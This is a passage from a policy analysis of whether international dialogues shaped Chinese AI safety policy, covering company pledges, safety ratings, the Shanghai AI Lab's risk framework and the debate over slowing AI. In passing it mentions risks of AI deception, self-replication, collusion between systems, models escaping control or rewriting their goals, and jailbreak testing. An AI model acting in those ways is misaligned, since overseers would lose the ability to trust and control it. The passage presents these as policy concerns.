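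CnAISDA has since become more visible, though mostly as a host. According to Concordia AI, it ran WAIC's first plenary session on AI safety in July 2025. Its panels there introduced subjects such as how to verify compliance with an AI agreement, and it reissued the company pledges under its own name. That October, the same three researchers reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, had publicly confirmed the government's backing. The association still had no staff or budget of its own.

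By 2026 two of CnAISDA's leading figures were helping to write Chinese standards. Zhou heads TC260's AI safety working group, and Wei Kai of CAICT became one of the group's vice-chairs, Concordia AI reports. But their existing posts would have made both men natural choices even if CnAISDA had never existed.

Paul Triolo, who attended WAIC in 2026, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute. His contribution to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes a network in which Shanghai supplies much of the technical testing and Beijing supplies the policy ideas and standards. He considers the Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of frontier models, but he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings affect regulatory approval.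 The lab also builds its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

### What the companies promised

Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. On 24 December that year, 17 Chinese firms, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body that works closely with CAICT. Two of those firms, 01.AI and MiniMax, then joined the Seoul commitments around the time of the Paris summit.

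The table sets the main clauses of the Seoul text beside the Chinese pledges as Concordia AI summarises them.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Assess risks across the life cycle, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Identify and reduce risks throughout development; test rigorously, for instance by red teaming (simulated attacks) |
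| Thresholds | Define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated | No separate pledge |
| Stopping | In the extreme, do not develop or release a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold | No separate pledge |
| Responsibility | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources within the company | Give resources to dedicated safety teams |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Strengthen the security of data, software and hardware |
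| Openness | Publish a safety framework; explain how outsiders are involved | Increase transparency and enable outside oversight |
| Research | Invest in better ways to assess and manage risks | Advance frontier safety research, especially on agents and robots |

The Seoul text and the Chinese pledges both cover testing, staff, transparency and research. They differ most on thresholds, which get more emphasis in the Seoul text and are what would oblige a company to hold back a product. A company could carry out all the Chinese pledges without deciding in advance what would make a model too dangerous to release.

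CAICT's follow-up is better evidence of foreign influence than the overlap between the pledges, since any two safety pledges will share some general promises. CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test data, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. It cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how each developer will respond as its models become more dangerous. CAICT clearly had these documents in mind as examples to follow, but both were public, so it could have found them without any dialogue. Colville's objection at the China Media Project, that the signatories may have had political controls in mind, also applies here.

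Some of the testing also came before the pledges. At the Seoul summit, Concordia AI's Brian Tse told ministers that at least one government-affiliated think tank and two state-funded labs in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaks.

### What the companies did

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. In October 2025, eight months after the deadline, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. By late 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

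The latest ratings are similar. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and none had published a safety framework. The reviewers credited Zhipu with some safety research of its own and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They described the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks.

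Comparing Zhipu with Alibaba gives a rough test of whether the foreign pledge mattered. Zhipu signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments and had sent people to IDAIS, while Alibaba signed only the Chinese ones. On a scale where a C is worth 2.0, Zhipu scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87. Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and the institute had noted in its December 2025 edition that Zhipu was sharing more about how it assessed risks. Signing in Seoul may have made Zhipu somewhat more open, but by mid-2026 it had not led to a framework or better overall marks.

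These grades may understate what Chinese companies do. The index relies on published material and survey answers, so it may miss anything firms reported to CAICT, as the Chinese pledges asked them to. The panel also included Stuart Russell, who helped to found IDAIS, and Zeng Yi, so it had ties to the network whose influence is in question. But people who visited the companies formed a similar impression. Alvin Wang Graylin, another visitor to WAIC in 2026, found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of obeying regulations. Graylin and colleagues report that loss of control was largely absent from the developers' priorities. Some developers told him that American chip controls left them with less computing power for testing. That may be true, but they also have a reason to say so, because they want the controls lifted.

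The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, AI research without human control, and collusion between systems. For each risk, it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" to mark an intolerable level. Developers should strengthen safeguards and control the release of a model that crosses a yellow line, and suspend development, release or both if it crosses a red line. The Chinese company pledges do not spell out this kind of stopping rule. No model crossed a red line in the first tests.

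The borrowing from abroad went beyond the text. AI Frontiers notes that the lab ran tests with Inspect, software made by the UK's institute, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the lab's risks and methods moving closer to those in Britain and the US. But the framework is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

Tests of the models give little sign that the pledges made a difference. In November 2025, according to Concordia AI, CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early set of results from Concordia's own monitoring, showed consistently low risk scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. Scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax all rose sharply and then fell, although only MiniMax had signed the Seoul commitments.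 The version of the monitor that Concordia launched at WAIC on 19 July 2026 recorded the severalfold rise in risk scores mentioned earlier. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that voluntary pledges, Chinese or foreign, were keeping risk down.

Chinese developers have shown signs of change since the summer. Concordia AI's autumn briefings describe a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and steps to curb the use of Kimi models in cyberattacks. American companies had staged or restricted releases earlier in the year, so Chinese developers had recent examples to copy. They may also have acted for commercial reasons or to satisfy regulators.

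More unusually, DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 26 November. Concordia designed and ran the tests, the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. DeepSeek had never signed the Seoul commitments and had dropped out of the reissued Chinese pledges, yet it accepted a form of scrutiny that both texts encourage. Choosing Concordia also links DeepSeek to people who take part in the international dialogues. However, if "0813" in the model's name is a date, the report appeared three months after that version, too late to influence its release.

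### How well Western companies kept their word

Western signatories have done better at publishing frameworks, though not uniformly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one. The French company Mistral, which signed in Seoul, was still being urged to publish a full framework in July 2026. It received an F in the Future of Life Institute's ratings and finished last, below DeepSeek. xAI also received an F, despite having a framework. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

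The stronger Western companies have also retreated from their hardest promise, which was to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped this pledge, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Their frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Chinese companies have fallen well short of the leading Western ones on disclosure and testing, but less so on willingness to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a pause only if other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

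## Would China's position have developed without the dialogues?

The founders of CnAISDA and the CAICT staff who followed up the company pledges knew of foreign examples. China might still have reached much the same position without the meetings. Its leaders have their own reasons to control AI and to promote it, and they want a say in international rules. Some Chinese scientists were worried before IDAIS began, Western essays circulate in translation, and new models have caused alarm in many countries.

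### Control and growth

In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan trace Chinese AI policy to how strong the leadership feels. Leaders relax the rules and use technology to drive growth when they think China is technologically vulnerable, and reassert political control when they feel strong. The paper divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | China's view of its own AI | Economy | Policy |
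|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up with the US | Steady growth of around 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in areas such as facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI; a general AI law delayed |
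| Since early 2025 | At the frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in a year | Faster adoption and tighter control at once |

The generative AI rules of 2023 are an example of this cycle. In April the CAC published a draft that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July included many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) signed it second, after the CAC, and in China the order of signatures indicates bureaucratic rank. In this account, the only important foreign influences were the creation of ChatGPT and the restrictions on chip exports.

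DeepSeek's success in January 2025 upset the cycle. Technological confidence and economic growth had previously risen and fallen together, but now confidence returned while the economy stayed weak. The leadership promoted AI throughout industry under a campaign called AI+, and also tightened its control over the people who build AI. Provincial officials reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, some of the company's staff reportedly gave up their passports, and leading researchers were told to avoid travelling to the US. These restrictions make scientific dialogue harder. Singer and Sheehan add that companies may now hesitate to depart from the party's unstated preferences, including on frontier safety.

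The cycle explains the strictness of Chinese rules better than it explains which dangers they cover. Senior academics took up catastrophic risk after the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when policy was loosening. If talk of such risk were only a cover for political control, it should have peaked during the crackdown. Singer and Sheehan themselves write that international conversations had begun to shape China's governance structures by the time policy was loosening.

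Sheehan has since described a longer sequence of "control, harness, govern". In a May 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he compares AI with the Chinese internet. The state first controlled online speech, then used the internet to upgrade the economy, and only later dealt with privacy, monopoly and other social effects. With AI, he dates the control phase to 2021–2023 and thinks the third phase is just beginning. In April 2026, regulators finalised rules on human-like chatbots, aimed at addiction and harm to minors. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, agrees that wider regulation of AI companies is bound to come. On this view, binding rules on frontier risk would eventually arrive with or without the dialogues.

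Domestic doubts about AI also have little to do with foreign safety research. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, collects Chinese complaints about duplicated investment, exaggerated claims for large models, job losses, and training data from outside the party's control. He concludes that the leadership increasingly takes the doubters into account. His main example is from July 2025, when Xi, worried about waste, asked officials whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Fu includes warnings of existential risk, but they come from Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, two scientists with many foreign contacts. Domestic debate alone might have made Beijing cautious about AI while leaving loss of control a low priority.

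Other observers are more suspicious of the official language. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), the leadership is relying on AI for a decade of growth but cannot let it disturb social stability or the party's hold on society. Jordan Schneider suspects that Xi's July 2026 speech on human control was partly a performance for foreigners. In *China's Mythos Moment*, published in his newsletter ChinaTalk, he compares it with Xi's 2017 speech at Davos, where Xi offered himself as a counterweight to Trump's tariffs. China then used economic coercion against South Korea, Japan and Australia. Schneider expects the security services to resist sharing any Chinese model with exceptional hacking abilities.

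His colleague Irene Zhang sees signs of real concern in a June 2026 press conference, where an NDRC vice minister, paraphrasing Xi, promised to control risks and "strengthen prevention". She takes this to mean that Beijing expects regulators to act before a danger spreads. She and her colleague both expect the state to restrict a sufficiently dangerous model, and Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced ones. Such limits could reduce the risk of misuse by criminals even if Beijing's motive were to keep a weapon for itself. They did not yet apply to the companies at the time of WAIC, where Graylin and colleagues found that the heads of Chinese labs reported no pressure to close their models. Kimi K3, a powerful open model, came out that month, apparently without close official scrutiny.

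### A seat where the rules are made

Gewirtz worked on the Biden administration's efforts to put AI safety on the agenda for the two presidents. He recalls that Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder". It was unhappy about export controls and saw the request as part of a heated competition. It agreed after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking carried little risk. He leaves open whether the Americans "wore them down or won them over". On his account, Chinese officials could have agreed to talk without changing their minds about the technology.

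A wish for standing would also explain Beijing's interest in new institutions. A country that fears exclusion from institutions run by others has good reason to found its own. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at WAIC and called for a governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". Ng and Chan report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that, at the same conference a year later, Xi again called for AI governance to be a global effort and criticised American curbs on sharing technology. The organisers of DigiChina's forum described the event as a crucial place for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

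MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives a more hopeful interpretation of the same record. MIRI is an American institute that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, and its memo lists Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. Most of them would be equally consistent with China seeking status. The most striking one came in July 2023, before both IDAIS and the Bletchley summit, when China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Chinese diplomats were therefore already talking about loss of control before the main dialogues and summits began, though by then ChatGPT had been out for eight months and Western scientists had issued public warnings.

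The desire for status explains gestures that foreigners can see and that require little of China, such as attending a summit, signing a declaration or supporting CnAISDA. It doesn't explain work aimed at a Chinese audience as well, because few foreign governments would notice whether CAICT tested models for deception or whether TC260 had a working group on AI safety.

### Where Chinese scientists got their ideas

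Wen Gao's 2021 paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-level ability across most tasks, appeared two years before IDAIS. Huang Tiejun, one of his co-authors and now chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, had already written in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain and keep improving itself. He was optimistic but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

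Foreign work had some influence on the 2021 paper. Logogram's newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares the paper's argument with Western work. Gao, Huang and their colleagues named three sources of danger: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". These roughly match an earlier Western division of the field into assurance (checking what a system is doing), robustness (keeping it reliable) and specification (giving it the right goal).

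Logogram also finds the paper confused. The paper uses "consciousness" in one place for something that would help AI learn as people do, and in another for something that would let it escape control. It recommends evolutionary algorithms for teaching AI human values, then calls that approach extremely difficult. Logogram's impression is that such views have not been rigorously debated. If so, meetings with foreign specialists could have sharpened ideas that Chinese scientists already held.

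Other prominent scientists drew on international research. Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the US. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. His roadmap for safe AGI adapts the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, an American computer scientist. Zeng Yi signed two public statements organised by American non-profits in 2023, one calling for a pause in training giant models and the other warning of extinction. In 2024 he said that a superintelligence might "see humans as humans see ants".

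Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, worried less about future superintelligence than about the faults of existing neural networks. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control only when robots approached human intelligence, but had lost it while machines were still "so rudimentary". He was thinking of problems such as deepfakes, and he dismissed the risk of people using AI to make weapons. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

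None of these arguments depends on Chinese philosophy. Huang ended his 2015 article with a sentence in Classical Chinese, but it was a translation of Alan Turing. Party ideas matter more when officials decide how to respond to a scientist's warning. "Bottom-line thinking" is the party's term for preparing for the worst outcome, and Xi spoke of reinforcing the "safety baseline" in his July 2026 speech, in ChinaTalk's translation. Gewirtz says he knows of no regime more given to catastrophic worst-case planning. Officials who plan this way have a reason to prepare for an unlikely disaster once someone persuades them it is possible.

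In a ChinaTalk interview, Sheehan tentatively suggested that Beijing worries less than Washington about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons because its fears centre on the US government. Gewirtz disagreed. He thought Chinese officials doubted that AI added much to what attackers could already do, though he said this assumption might be changing. If Gewirtz is right, sharing test results could change minds in Beijing, but such evidence would have less effect if Sheehan is right.

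Logogram makes a good case that the scientists are not speaking to impress foreigners. Most of the statements it examines were in Chinese, many in speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. Some experts may still want to be seen among the world's far-sighted thinkers, and Logogram finds this more likely when their interest is recent and limited. Zhou has backed his words with one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. Huang's academy has produced little safety research, although he signed the 2023 call for a pause.

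### Reading without meeting

Western ideas can also reach a large Chinese public without dialogue. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports on a study of 61 Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays. "Situational Awareness" argues for American dominance in AI, and "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027" imagines a US–China race, and "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, surveys the dangers of powerful AI.

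Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on the content of the essay they covered. Only 43% mentioned US–China competition, though it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% among sources covering "AI 2027" and 18% among those covering Amodei's essay. Editors often softened or removed passages about the Communist Party. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". Since the originals were freely available in China, the study attributes the cuts mainly to the choices of writers and editors, not to state orders.

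Amodei's essay and "AI 2027" probably had more than a million readers each. The study suggests that technology commentators may influence officials and AI company staff, much as journalists and academics have contributed ideas to earlier Chinese regulations. It does not trace any policy to an essay, and a neutral summary is weak evidence that its readers were persuaded. State-linked organizations also showed little interest. A state media outlet covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The study does weaken any argument that a phrase reached Chinese officials through the dialogues just because both sides use it, since by 2026 an official could have come across the idea of loss of control on WeChat.

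### ChatGPT and Mythos

Sheehan thinks Chinese views on AI safety have changed largely because the technology has changed and, to a lesser extent, because groups within China promoted the issue until some leaders took notice. ChatGPT fits this account because it alarmed scientists, though it also led the government to loosen its rules. After regulators expanded the sections on misuse and loss of control in their 2025 framework, Sheehan asked people involved what the change meant. They said the subject was on the agenda, but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

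Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026, was a more direct shock. Sheehan called it "the bomb that scrambles this equation". Some of his contacts said officials in Beijing regarded it as another familiar cyber problem, while others found them shaken and eager to talk. Mythos changed minds in the Trump administration, which had mocked AI safety until then. American officials did not need dialogue with foreigners to be persuaded, and the same may be true of Chinese officials.

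A shock can alarm officials but leave them unsure how to respond. Fear of Mythos could lead a government to test its own models, patch its networks, or build an equivalent weapon. Sheehan thinks technical talks on testing models could help, because Chinese companies test for frontier risks far less than American ones do. He thought in May that Washington, not Beijing, was pushing to discuss the subject.

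*'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, said in September 2026 that Chinese labs could not yet perceive the risks American labs were reporting, and that they should build faster. Huawei sells the chips they would need, so he has a commercial interest in that advice. But if he is right about what the labs can perceive, that is another reason to expect some concern to develop as Chinese models become more capable, with or without the dialogues.

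### The calls for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI. In June and July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of AI companies said that safety might require it. Chinese media reported some of these statements, and Beijing did not respond. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he set out a plan for slowing down and called for tighter chip controls on China. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world.

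Two days later China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering". The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) describes the ministry as responding to the Anthropic CEO's position on chips. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

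Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that many readers mistook the official criticism for a rejection of pacing itself, when most of it concerned how Amodei spoke about China. Beijing's silence over the summer supports their argument, since the earlier calls had not come with an attack on the Communist Party. State media also left some room for agreement. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused American companies of trying to protect their market dominance, but accepted that "legitimate safety concerns" needed global discussion. Chen (2026) argued in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that winning a race would not free anyone from the risks.

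Sheehan and Zhuang find scepticism rather than rejection among Chinese technologists and policy experts. Some doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that a slowdown could work. In private, some influential members of the policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response. Outsiders cannot check those conversations or tell how many people share the view. Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

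The public answer became firmer in December. Amodei and Altman had just published new essays saying their companies had slowed some of their own work. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao replied that "Development is paramount". *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's report of the event. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing limits imposed "simply because of one concern or another". Gao sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, so his view carries some weight, though he was not announcing policy.

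Gao made an exception for systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he would restrict. This is close to the danger he described in 2021, so he has apparently held the concern for five years without concluding that the whole field should slow down. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful figures with vested interests. But he also called for mandatory incident reporting and compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

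Xue Lan, who moderated the session, made the most cautious remark that Kanchwala reports. He warned that companies might not know when a model was about to cross the limits set for it. The IDAIS meetings could have contributed to his caution, though his work on human control began before them.
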